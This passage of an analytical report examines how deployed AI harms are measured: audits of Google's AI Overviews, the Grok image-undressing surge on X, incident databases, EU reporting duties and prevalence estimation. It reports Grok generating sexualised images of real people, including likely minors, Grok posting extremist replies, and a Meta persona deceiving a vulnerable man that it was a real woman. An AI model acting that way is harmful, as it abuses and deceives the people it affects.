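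That 22.2% applies to 2,065 overviews, so about 458 of them contained such a claim, or 13% of all 3,474 usable overviews. If the marking is right, the rate for the whole set is at least that high, but nobody checked the other 1,409 overviews for a specific error because the doctors hadn't listed one.

GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors slightly more often than doctors agreed with each other, so it is a reasonable grader. The length of HealthBench questions is a bigger problem, because they average 44 words and few people type that much into a search box. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the analysis with the shorter questions and reached the same main conclusions. Omissions also appear in answers to real searches. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) used 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care and, according to Agnoli and colleagues, found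 that most overviews left out basic medical safeguards.

Each question also went to Google only once. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* notes that identical searches seconds apart can produce different overviews. The audit therefore can't show whether an error reaches all users or only some.

Audits of the links in AI overviews give very different results depending on the questions asked. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study of 55,393 searches in which one claim in nine was not supported by its sources. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a test using hard factual questions that the AI company Oumi ran for the New York Times.

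| Audit | Questions | Claims their sources didn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Petrova | Trending searches | 11% |
| Webb | Hard factual questions | 33% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions | 43% |

The studies also used different software to judge support, so the questions explain only part of the gap. The health figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 31% to 55%. An unsupported claim may still be true, and readers can't treat links as a sign that an answer is right. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well the sources supported an overview and how accurate it was, and overviews without any sources scored about as well as the rest.

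### Google's objections

Oumi found that 91% of overviews contained the correct answer in February 2026, up from 85% the previous October. Google said the study had "serious holes", because the questions didn't resemble real searches and some of the reference answers were wrong. Webb replied that Gemini models' scores on Oumi's question set are within about three percentage points of their scores on Google's corrected version. That addresses the wrong reference answers but not the unrealistic questions. The Decoder points out that the set contains only questions that at least one AI model had failed to answer correctly, so it should produce more errors than ordinary use.

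Google made a similar complaint in July, after Common Sense Media called its AI search features an "unacceptable risk" for children. A spokesperson told Android Authority that the testers had used "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries" (McNeal, 2026, *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe*). The objection is fair in that such queries can't show how often errors occur in ordinary use, but only Google knows what people really ask. It could have doctors check the AI answers to a random sample of real health searches and publish the error rate.

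### Wrong answers shown and people misled

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year. Search Engine Land combined this with Oumi's 9% error rate and concluded that tens of millions of answers an hour may be wrong. Chandler (2026) estimated up to 225 billion a year in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*. These totals depend heavily on the share of searches that show an overview. That share was 42% in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), the study that Petrova reported on, found overviews on 13.7% of trending searches, but on 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

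| Share of searches with an overview | Wrong overviews a year | Wrong overviews an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 450 billion | 51 million |
| 50% | 225 billion | 26 million |
| 42% | 189 billion | 22 million |
| 13.7% | 62 billion | 7 million |

Chandler's total matches the second row. Even the bottom row is probably too high, since the 9% comes from unusually hard questions.

None of these totals measures how many people were misled. Suppose Google shows a million health overviews and 1% of them, far below the rate in the HealthBench audit, contain a dangerous error. Of the 10,000 dangerous answers, perhaps 7,000 have the error read by someone and 4,000 of those readers believe it, but 1,000 of them would have picked up the same error from the ordinary results. The overviews would then have misled 3,000 people, and fewer still would act on what they read. An audit can estimate the error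 rate, but the other numbers here are invented, and Oumi's test also lacks a comparison with ordinary results.

Evidence on whether people believe the overviews conflicts. In *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, an interview study, five participants said they skipped them, one because Google's AI had once advised people to eat rocks. Most of those who read them were sceptical, and nobody reported ending a search at an overview. Yet Agarwal and Sen's experiment showed that people click fewer links when an overview appears. People may check less than they say, although some will have read the text under the links without clicking.

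In January 2026 the Guardian found that Google's AI Overviews gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without mentioning that these vary with age, sex, ethnicity and nationality. A sick person could have concluded that they were healthy. Google removed the overviews for certain medical searches and said that it doesn't comment on individual removals (Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026)). According to Android Authority, it removed them only for the specific phrases the newspaper had flagged. The fault was easy to demonstrate because anyone could type in the same words and get the same kind of answer. An outsider would have needed Google's search logs and patients' medical records to find out how many patients had read those ranges and put off seeing a doctor.

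## Incident reports: Grok's image editing on X and other cases

Outsiders had much more evidence to work with when X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, because the @grok account posted the results publicly. Three groups measured them within weeks, and the case is probably the best-documented failure of an embedded model so far.

### From launch to investigation

xAI, which makes Grok and owned X at the time, had added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content to Grok's own website in August 2025. According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), X users increasingly asked the public @grok account to undress people during December. Its timeline also lists, under 28 December, an apology from the account for a sexualised image of two girls.

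X introduced one-click photo editing on 29 December. Two days later Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surged, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). By 3 January the Grok account had posted that "we" were urgently fixing "lapses in safeguards" (quoted in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, Fatimah, 2026). A language model writes the account's replies, so neither this post nor the apology is good evidence of what xAI's staff knew.

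X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, or on 8 January, according to Conger and colleagues. AI Forensics reports that verified users had made 22% of the images until then. If verified users carried on as before, the restriction would have cut output by 78% without any change to the model. On 14 January X added technical blocks on edits that undress real people in pictures. The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January.

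### Three measurements

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) is the source of the most quoted figure, about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days. The centre is a campaigning non-profit, and Musk sued it in 2023 over earlier research on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January. The New York Times and AI Forensics made their own measurements and found lower shares of sexualised images.

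| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Conger and colleagues | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January | 31 December to 8 January | 25 December to 1 January |
| Images examined | 20,000, drawn at random from 4.6 million | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | 20,000, collected without a content filter |
| What counted | Sexual positions, revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or sexualised fluids | Sexualised images of women | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis |
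| Share | 65% | At least 41% | 53% |
| Estimated total | 3 million | At least 1.8 million out of 4.4 million | None |

Sampling error explains very little of the gap, because the 95% margin of error on 65% is about 0.7 percentage points for a random sample of 20,000.

The definitions explain much more. AI Forensics found that 81% of the images with people in minimal attire showed women. These images of women made up about 43% of all the images, close to the 41% that Conger and colleagues found for women alone. The Center for Countering Digital Hate also counted men, children and sexual poses, so its share should be higher.

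The classifiers differed too. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find pictures of women and a second to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. An image had to pass both models to be counted, so a mistake by either could exclude it. If each model independently caught a hypothetical 90% of the images it should have caught, the pair would catch 81%, and a true share of 51% would appear as 41%. AI Forensics used a small Gemini model and checked 100 images by hand, which is enough to reveal a large error but leaves a margin of about ten percentage points.

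AI Forensics also covered a different period. Only the last two of its eight days fell after Musk's post, so its sample mostly reflects Grok's use before the surge. By 13 and 14 January, the share in minimal attire had fallen below 10%.

None of these figures measures how many images were made without consent. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted that the Center for Countering Digital Hate hadn't considered the prompts, so its total could include images of invented people and of users who asked for pictures of themselves. Nobody has measured how much of the total was abusive, but the large number of requests to change strangers' photographs makes it very likely that much of it was.

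Early estimates were far lower. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cites the detection company Copyleaks, which saw roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December. Copyleaks called its figure conservative and had counted only the images it could observe. The later estimate of 3 million sexualised images works out at 190 a minute. A regulator who relied on the Copyleaks figure in the first week would have badly underestimated the problem.

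### The estimate of 23,000 images of children

The most serious figure, an estimated 23,300 sexualised images likely to show children, is based on the fewest observations. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the underlying counts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate judged that 101 sexualised images in the sample of 20,000 were likely to show children. Each sampled image represents about 231 of the 4.6 million images, so the estimate is 101 × 231, or about 23,300.

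The standard deviation of a count of rare events is roughly the square root of the count, here about 10. Two standard deviations on either side of 101 give a range of 81 to 121 images. Multiplying by 231 gives roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images on X.

This range covers only sampling error, not mistakes about who is a child or what is sexualised. Such mistakes matter more when the thing being counted is rare. If the software wrongly flagged one in 400 of the other images, about 50 of the 101 would be false alarms. Correcting for these would cut the estimate by about half, while correcting for missed images would raise it. People checking the flagged images could remove the false alarms, but they wouldn't find the images the software had missed.

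AI Forensics manually reviewed the images of people who appeared to be 18 or younger and found 30 that showed young women or girls in minimal attire. That is 0.15% of its sample, compared with 0.5% in the other sample. Sampling error alone can't explain the gap, but the comparison is rough because the definitions and dates differ, and the problem may have grown after Musk's post. AI Forensics' more widely quoted figure of 2% covers everyone who looked 18 or younger, however they were dressed.

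Vergnolle writes that "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material were generated and spread on X. That is too strong, since 23,000 is the middle of a range. Child sexual abuse material is also a legal category, and neither research group made a legal finding about each picture. The case would still be serious at half of the lower figure, which is more than 9,000 images in eleven days.

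On 15 January, 29% of the 101 images were still accessible on X, according to Engadget. Scaling up in the same way gives about 6,800 images, but the margin of error is wide because the estimate rests on only 29 images. Some images remained available at their direct web addresses after X removed the posts.

### What the model, the public reply and the audience added

Grok's own app and website give a rough idea of what the model could do without X. The images there were worse than those on X. AI Forensics and Wired found full nudity and sexual acts. AI Forensics found such content in the overwhelming majority of the 2,000 Grok conversations it analysed, but it doesn't say how it sampled them, so the share may not apply to the app as a whole. Indicator reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child abuse imagery, had found sexual imagery of children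 made with the app.

X made Grok's images public and attached them to the victim's own post. Someone using the Grok app would have had to save the picture, open X and publish it under their own name. AI Forensics found that 95% of mentions of @grok were replies, and that in 97.5% of those replies the person mentioning @grok wasn't the author of the original post. X didn't make the individual images more explicit, since the model could already produce them and the filters on the @grok account were, if anything, stricter than those on the app.

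The effect of the button and of the audience is harder to separate. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and 4.4 million in the nine days after them, about fourteen times as many. But the first period already includes two days with the new button. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's total starts when the button did and is about 200,000 higher than Conger and colleagues' total, which starts on 31 December. If the two totals are comparable, a subtraction gives three stages:

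| Period | Images a day (rough) |
|---|---|
| 22 to 28 December, before the button | 16,000 |
| 29 and 30 December, with the button | 100,000 |
| 31 December to 8 January, after Musk's post | 490,000 |

On these figures, the button increased output about sixfold, and the attention that followed increased it another fivefold. The middle row is uncertain because it comes from a small difference between two large totals, and a 2% error in either total would change it by nearly half. Requests were rising through December anyway, and Musk's post might have had much less effect if editing had still been awkward.

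What ended the surge is equally unclear. AI Forensics took the fall below 10% as a sign of new safeguards, which is plausible. But X had restricted the feature to paying users a few days earlier, and their requests may differ from other users'. Conger and colleagues found that the account later largely refused to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

All of these studies counted images, so the number of times people viewed them is unknown. Most may have had small audiences, since *Asking Grok* found a median of 44 views for the account's replies. An image that few people see can still harm the teenager it depicts if those people are her classmates.

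### How much was foreseeable

AI Forensics calls the abuse "foreseeable misuse" because the system carried out simple requests, without users needing any tricks. The history before the launch supports this, since such requests had been rising on X itself and xAI had deliberately offered adult content since August. A few dozen abusive test requests through the button would almost certainly have exposed the fault. Vergnolle cites reporting that Grok's safety team supposedly had two or three people for most of 2025. If so, nobody may have had time to run even that test, though this would hardly excuse the failure.

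Other things emerged only through use, including how quickly people copied each other after a celebrity's joke and who the victims would be. Only 6% of the images in AI Forensics' sample showed recognisable public figures, though a tester might have worried mainly about film stars and politicians. In some of the worst cases a teenager had asked for a harmless edit of her own photograph, and strangers in the replies then asked for sexualised or degrading versions. Users also had Grok make Nazi and Islamic State propaganda, which a test limited to nudity would have missed.

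X could fairly point out that nothing on this scale had happened on a public platform before. Conger and colleagues mention Mr. Deepfakes, a forum that hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos at its peak in 2023. Grok posted at least forty times as many sexualised images of women in nine days, though the comparison is loose because most of them were much milder than those videos.

Still, X could have seen that it should delay the launch without predicting the volume. If it had expected no growth, it would have forecast another 312,000 images in nine days, and AI Forensics' sample suggests that around half would have shown people in minimal attire. X could also have checked its logs to see how many of its existing edits came from strangers' requests. A forecast of perhaps 150,000 images of people in minimal attire would have been reason enough to delay, even though it would have been too low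 by more than a factor of ten.

### The investigations and the new ban

The Commission wrote in January that the risks "seem to have materialised", but it had not announced a decision by early December. If the Commission proves its case, X will have broken Articles 34, 35 and 42 of the Digital Services Act, according to Advanced Television's *EC probes Grok, X*. The Commission also extended an older case about X's recommender to cover the switch to a Grok-based ranker. It has ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. Those documents may show what X's staff knew before 29 December, which could settle the argument about foreseeability.

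In a separate case, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry in February into whether X had a lawful basis for processing people's pictures, built data protection into the feature, and carried out the impact assessment that EU privacy law requires for risky processing. This is another assessment required before release, and it covers the people in the photographs as well as the users. The regulator doesn't appear to have published a decision.

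The UK case shows how the law can separate a model from its platform. Ofcom has been investigating X since 12 January (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that British law treats an AI image shared on a social network like any other user's post. Chatbots can fall outside the law if users can interact only with the bot, it doesn't search several websites, and it can't make pornography. In February, according to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom decided that its investigation into X couldn't cover xAI, the company that could retrain the model.

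Ofcom also planned its own audit of Grok on X for February and March, using accounts and devices it controls. In October it narrowed the case to illegal content, after X fixed a separate fault that let unverified accounts see some pornography. Ofcom has not yet issued a provisional finding. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Reports of the original fault have continued. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) cites Reuters' finding that Grok still made sexualised images after users said that the subjects hadn't consented. In June, *X's Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported on new research with a similar result. *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Canadian Center for Child Protection found in September that Grok was still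 generating banned content. These reports establish that the safeguards sometimes fail, but not how often.

The Digital Omnibus ban on systems that make intimate images without consent has applied since 2 December 2026. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. National authorities and the AI Office enforce the ban. On the ban's first day, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act to ask Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop such apps from spreading.

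The ban might not cover the typical Grok image. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) describes the rule as covering realistic images of someone's intimate parts or of sexually explicit activities. An image edited to put a colleague in a bikini may show neither. AI Forensics warned in January that laws limited to explicit images would miss much of the harm, and gave the removal of a Muslim woman's hijab as another example. The Commission's guidelines are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, so the boundary may become clearer.

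Enforcement will also be difficult. Mantzarlis found nine of the ten most-visited "nudifier" sites still accessible in Germany and Italy on the first morning. They had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, so blocking Grok would not end this kind of abuse. The sites mostly rely on a box users tick to confirm consent. To avoid abusing a real person, Mantzarlis and a colleague tested ten sites with an AI-generated face. None refused it because of its content, and six produced a nude picture for free. But a synthetic face can't give or withhold consent, so the test doesn't prove that a site broke the rule. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either inspect how the sites process pictures or allow tests with images that real people have donated.

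### Two other failures

In July 2025, the @grok account praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI switched off its replies after about sixteen hours. In its apology, xAI said that the underlying language model had not changed, but that a software update had restored old instructions for the bot to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to worry about offending people. As a result, its replies in extremist threads became extremist too.

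A test of the model alone would have missed this fault, because it came from a few lines of instructions and from what other people on X were writing. But it was easy to test for on the platform. xAI said it found the responsible lines by removing instructions and rerunning the bot, and it could have run much the same experiment before the update with a few hundred hostile threads. Withdrawing the instructions also fixed the fault centrally, but people would have kept the pictures they had already saved even if the image editor had been withdrawn.

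The second case involved a single conversation. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a 76-year-old man from New Jersey, cognitively impaired since a stroke, had been chatting on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona made by Meta. Its messages were flirtatious, repeatedly assured him that he was talking to a real woman, and gave him an address in New York. He set out to meet her, fell on the way, and died of his injuries in March. The chat carried a notice that the messages were AI-generated, but the first few texts pushed it off the screen.

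Reuters also obtained Meta's internal rules for its chatbots. They didn't prohibit a bot from claiming to be a real person, and they allowed romantic conversations with children until Reuters asked about that passage and Meta removed it. A reader of those rules could have foreseen that a persona would deceive a confused user, though nobody could have foreseen the fall. It's unclear from the report how many other people believed that Billie was real. One death isn't a systemic risk on most definitions, but the family had found one result of rules that applied to Meta's chatbots generally and so reached a very large audience.

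### What incident databases count

Incident databases collect cases like these so that developers and regulators can learn from them. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, takes reports from the public. Its editors review them and group those about the same event under one number. The OECD runs a more automated monitor, which uses software to scan the news, classify articles as describing an incident (harm that has happened) or a hazard (harm that could plausibly happen), and group related articles.

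The monitor has at least two entries for Grok's images. OECD's *Grok AI Under Global Scrutiny for Generating Sexualized and Abusive Deepfake Content* (2026) includes an article about X's restrictions and another that also discusses Meta's camera glasses. The software labelled the first article an incident because it mentioned the earlier harm, although it was reporting the response to that harm. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) covers the same surge of images.

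The second entry's AI-generated summary presents "around 3 million non-consensual sexualized images" as fact. The original figure was a scaled-up estimate, and the original didn't establish whether the images were non-consensual. The OECD warns that the monitor doesn't represent its official views, but a researcher who copied the entry into a spreadsheet could easily lose that warning and the margin of error.

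Merging duplicate entries wouldn't make the totals comparable. The number of entries for a product is roughly

uses × harm per use × share of harms that become entries.

A database records only the result. With invented numbers, two assistants might look like this:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1 billion | 50 million |
| Harms per million conversations | 1 | 10 |
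| Actual harms | 1,000 | 500 |
| Share that become entries | 2% | 1% |
| Entries | 20 | 5 |

Assistant A has four times as many entries, but a conversation with B is ten times as dangerous. A rise in entries over time is just as ambiguous, because it could mean more harm, more users or more journalists looking for incidents. Public failures like Grok's are also much more likely to become entries than private ones like Billie's, and a ranker that makes millions of feeds slightly worse may never produce an event that anyone could record.

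Incident counts are also a poor measure of scale, since one man's death and 3 million images could each be one incident. The databases are much better as collections of precedents, which may be more useful than any total for an ad hoc assessment. A company planning a new image editor can look up Grok and learn to test public replies to strangers' photographs.

### Reporting incidents to regulators

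Databases depend on what journalists and volunteers notice. The EU's AI Act also obliges some companies to report serious incidents themselves. It defines these as incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that lead, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
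- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring. A general chatbot or image editor on a social network doesn't normally count as high-risk. Article 55 is more relevant to embedded models. It requires developers of models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for these reports, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

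| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

xAI signed the Code's safety chapter, so the images look like a case for the fifteen-day deadline. Yet several points are open to argument. The picture generator may be a separate model from the language model that reads the request, and may be too small to count as a model with systemic risk. The images would also have to involve a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, which is close to what the Irish regulator has spent most of 2026 investigating. xAI would have had to decide that for itself in about two weeks. The duty had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could fine developers for ignoring it only from August 2026.

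These reports go to regulators, and the AI Act doesn't require anyone to publish them, so outsiders can't tell whether xAI filed one. The Digital Services Act has no general equivalent for platforms. They must tell the authorities about suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety, but this duty wouldn't cover a ranking system that gradually makes people more hostile.

Even when the duty to report is clear, a company must first learn of the incident. If a man in the EU died today as the man in New Jersey did, and Meta's model counted as one with systemic risk, Meta would have ten days to report the death after learning that the model was involved. But Meta's records would show only an invitation followed by no more messages, and the hospital's would show a fall. In the New Jersey case, the family found the chat and gave it to Reuters.

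## Monitoring whole populations after release

Population-level monitoring measures use, exposure or harm across a platform's whole user base or a representative sample of it. It relies less on chance than reports from families, who can report a harmful chat only if somebody finds it. Most of the evidence comes from the platform's own logs, and surveys can cover some of what the logs don't record.

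### What to count

A company can count outputs, exposures, people affected or outcomes, and the same problem can look rare in one count and common in another. The table gives invented figures for one week of an image tool's use on a platform with 100 million users.

| Quantity | Problem cases | Total | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs: pictures the tool made | 2,000 abusive pictures | 10 million | 0.02% |
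| Exposures: viewings of those pictures | 20 million | 1 billion | 2% |
| People affected: users who saw an abusive picture | 12 million | 100 million | 12% |
| Outcomes: people pictured who stop posting photographs | 300 | 1,800 | 17% |

The company could truthfully announce that 99.98% of the pictures were harmless in the same week that about one user in eight saw an abusive one, because the recommender gave the average abusive picture 10,000 views and the average picture 100. Conversely, if one man makes 100,000 abusive pictures and keeps them to himself, the number of abusive outputs rises sharply but exposures hardly change.

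Scam advertising on Facebook and Instagram illustrates the gap between the number of outputs and the number of exposures. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that millions of deceptive ads produced billions of impressions in the EU, which is very roughly a thousand views per ad. Some of the ads used AI-generated content to impersonate public figures. The announcement doesn't estimate how many people saw the ads or lost money.

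### Estimating prevalence from a sample

A company can estimate how often users see a problem by drawing viewings at random from its logs and having trained people label them. Sampling viewings rather than posts makes a picture with a million views a million times as likely to be drawn as a picture with one. If the problem occurs in 0.1% of viewings, a sample of 20,000 will contain about 20 cases, with a 95% margin of error of about 9 either way. Reducing the margin to a tenth of the estimate would take about 384,000 labelled viewings. At 30 seconds per viewing, a single measurement of one problem would then take 3,200 hours of work.

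A classifier, software that sorts items into categories, does this far more cheaply but makes mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful items it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless items it does not flag. The table shows the results of applying a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity to a million viewings, of which 0.1% are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
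|---|---|---|
| Harmful (1,000) | 900 | 100 |
| Harmless (999,000) | 9,990 | 989,010 |

About 92% of the 10,890 flags are false. A company that published the flagged share as the prevalence would report 1.09%, nearly eleven times the true figure. If it knows the classifier's error rates, it can work backwards:

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

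Here that is 0.00089 divided by 0.89, which gives the correct 0.1%.

The estimated prevalence depends heavily on the classifier's specificity. If the company enters 98.95% instead of 99%, it gets a prevalence of 0.04%. Entering 99.05% gives 0.16%, and entering 98.9% gives a result below zero. Reviewers would have to label about 152,000 harmless items to measure the specificity to within 0.05 percentage points, so the classifier saves much less human work than it seemed to.

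It is usually better for reviewers to check a random sample of the flagged items and another of the rest. Among 1,000 flagged items they would find about 83 harmful ones, which implies roughly 900 among all the flags. The number of harmful items among the unflagged is harder to estimate, because there are only 100 in 989,110. A sample of 1,000 would probably contain none, and by the rule of three there could still be almost 3,000. The company would know that the prevalence was around 0.09% or more, but it couldn't rule out 0.39%. Reviewers can narrow this range by sampling mainly from items the classifier nearly flagged, as long as they weight the results so that an item with a 1 in 100 chance of selection counts as 100 items.

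Classifier errors also make changes in prevalence hard to see. If the true prevalence doubled to 0.2%, the flagged share would rise only from 1.09% to 1.18%, and a routine update to the classifier could easily hide that increase. A company that replaces its classifier should run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks.

### What OpenAI found in its logs

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how common three kinds of distress are among ChatGPT's users. The numbers of people in the table are based on the weekly audience of more than 800 million reported in TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

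| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added to get a total. In the first row, the share of users counts only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

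OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, reviewed its definitions with outside mental health experts, and measured real traffic. It called the results initial estimates that could change materially. In a footnote, it compared the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI's estimate for messages with signs of psychosis or mania is also one in 10,000. At that prevalence, 99% of the flags from the classifier in the worked example would be false, and slightly more than half would be false even with 99.99% specificity. OpenAI gave no error rates or margins of error and didn't explain whether it had corrected for false alarms, so the 560,000 figure could be far off.

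The figures also don't measure harm done by ChatGPT. OpenAI points out that distress exists in every society, and many of these people were presumably suicidal before they opened the app. Some may have got useful help from it. The estimates show how many people in danger use ChatGPT, and so how much could depend on its answers.

OpenAI also estimated how much an update to GPT-5 reduced answers that fell short of its standards. It published results for both real conversations and deliberately hard tests, which allows a rare comparison. The last column is calculated from the test scores before and after the update.

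| Area | Reduction in real conversations | Reduction in hard tests |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 89% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 94% |

The tests predicted the direction of change in all three areas but overstated the improvement in two. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built its new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly. This may explain the overstatement, because a new model will tend to do better on cases selected this way even if it is no better on average.

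The percentages don't show how often bad answers occur in real conversations. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning got one relevant answer a week, 42,000 of those answers would be bad at the 3.5% rate and 4,200 at the 0.35% rate. The ratings are also somewhat noisy, since the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

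X's 2025 risk assessment has no comparable figure for Grok in its public text. Google's 2026 assessment covers suicide and self-harm, and the weekly share of Gemini users who show signs of suicidal planning would help readers judge the size of the risk. Companies would have to use the same definitions and period for such figures to be comparable. The period matters because a weekly rate of 0.15% could mean 0.15% over four weeks, if the same people show these signs every week, or 0.6%, if they are different people each week.

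### Asking the users

Repeated surveys can help measure effects that logs can't show, such as whether a picture humiliated someone or whether a person believed an answer. Each month, a new random sample is asked the same question, for instance whether in the past week they have seen a sexualised picture of someone they know. If 2% of 10,000 respondents say yes, the margin of error is about 0.3 percentage points, so a rise to 2.5% would be noticeable. With 1,000 respondents, the margin is 0.9 points, and the same rise would be too small to distinguish from sampling error.

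Surveys have an advantage over user reports because a survey question stays the same when a platform makes reporting easier. In December 2026 Meta made binding commitments to simplify its reporting tools, according to Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026). If reports on Instagram double next year, the cause could be more harm or easier reporting.

Survey questions have to be about people's experience. The European Board for Digital Services cites a 2025 Eurobarometer poll in which 93% of Europeans favoured action to protect minors from social media's effect on their mental health. The poll measured public support for action, but it doesn't show how many minors had been harmed or whether an AI feature was involved.

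People also can't report what they didn't notice. Someone who took the wrong dose on a search engine's advice may blame the illness, and users can't tell when a recommender shifts their feed slightly to the political right. Surveys of current users also miss people who have left the platform, such as a woman who deleted her account after strangers edited her photographs, so at least some surveys should draw on the general population.

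### Getting the logs under Article 40

Outside researchers could check a company's figures if they could draw their own sample from its logs. Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act is meant to allow this for non-public data. The detailed rules took effect and the European Commission's application portal opened on 29 October 2025 (Bundesnetzagentur, *Stronger enforcement of the Digital Services Act through data access*, 2025). By 19 May 2026, national regulators had received 49 applications, some of them about AI features (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). They had not approved any by mid-September, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, cited in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

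A rejected request for TikTok data shows what regulators expect from researchers. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their team's request for data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team applied in the Netherlands as soon as the portal opened, but the Irish regulator made the decision because TikTok has its EU base in Ireland. In February, it rejected the application on five of seven criteria. The team hadn't proved that they qualified as researchers, partly because they had sent documents in the wrong language. They also hadn't given enough information about their independence from commercial interests, their data security, why they needed the data and time periods they requested, or how they would publish results without exposing personal data.

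Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this. They had treated the request like a grant application, but it is a legal procedure that a company can challenge in court, and it needs the university's lawyers and security staff from the start. They also accept, reasonably, that such sensitive data should be hard to get, and conversations about suicide are more sensitive than TikTok videos. But the decision alone took nearly four months, and the system had produced no approvals after ten months, which left outsiders with no independent way to check any company's figures.

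The Act doesn't define "data", so its meaning is also in dispute. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms narrow the term to aggregated, predefined datasets. This would seriously restrict research on an embedded model. Researchers could relabel a random sample of Meta AI conversations to find out how often Meta's classifier was wrong, but they couldn't do this with only Meta's totals. Bruns says researchers have also asked for data from platforms' own A/B tests, which could contain the comparison groups that ordinary logs lack.

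Article 40(12) covers researchers' access to public data. X withdrew its free research API in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later (Boutopoulou (2026), *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). X was fined in December 2025, partly for failing to give researchers effective access (Pingen (2026), *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*). Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* lists the obstacles as restrictive eligibility rules, slow reviews, tight quotas and a block on scraping, the automated collection of data from web pages. Under the decision, X can't use prices to restrict this research or reject applicants merely because they have no institutional affiliation (Tech Policy Press, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*).

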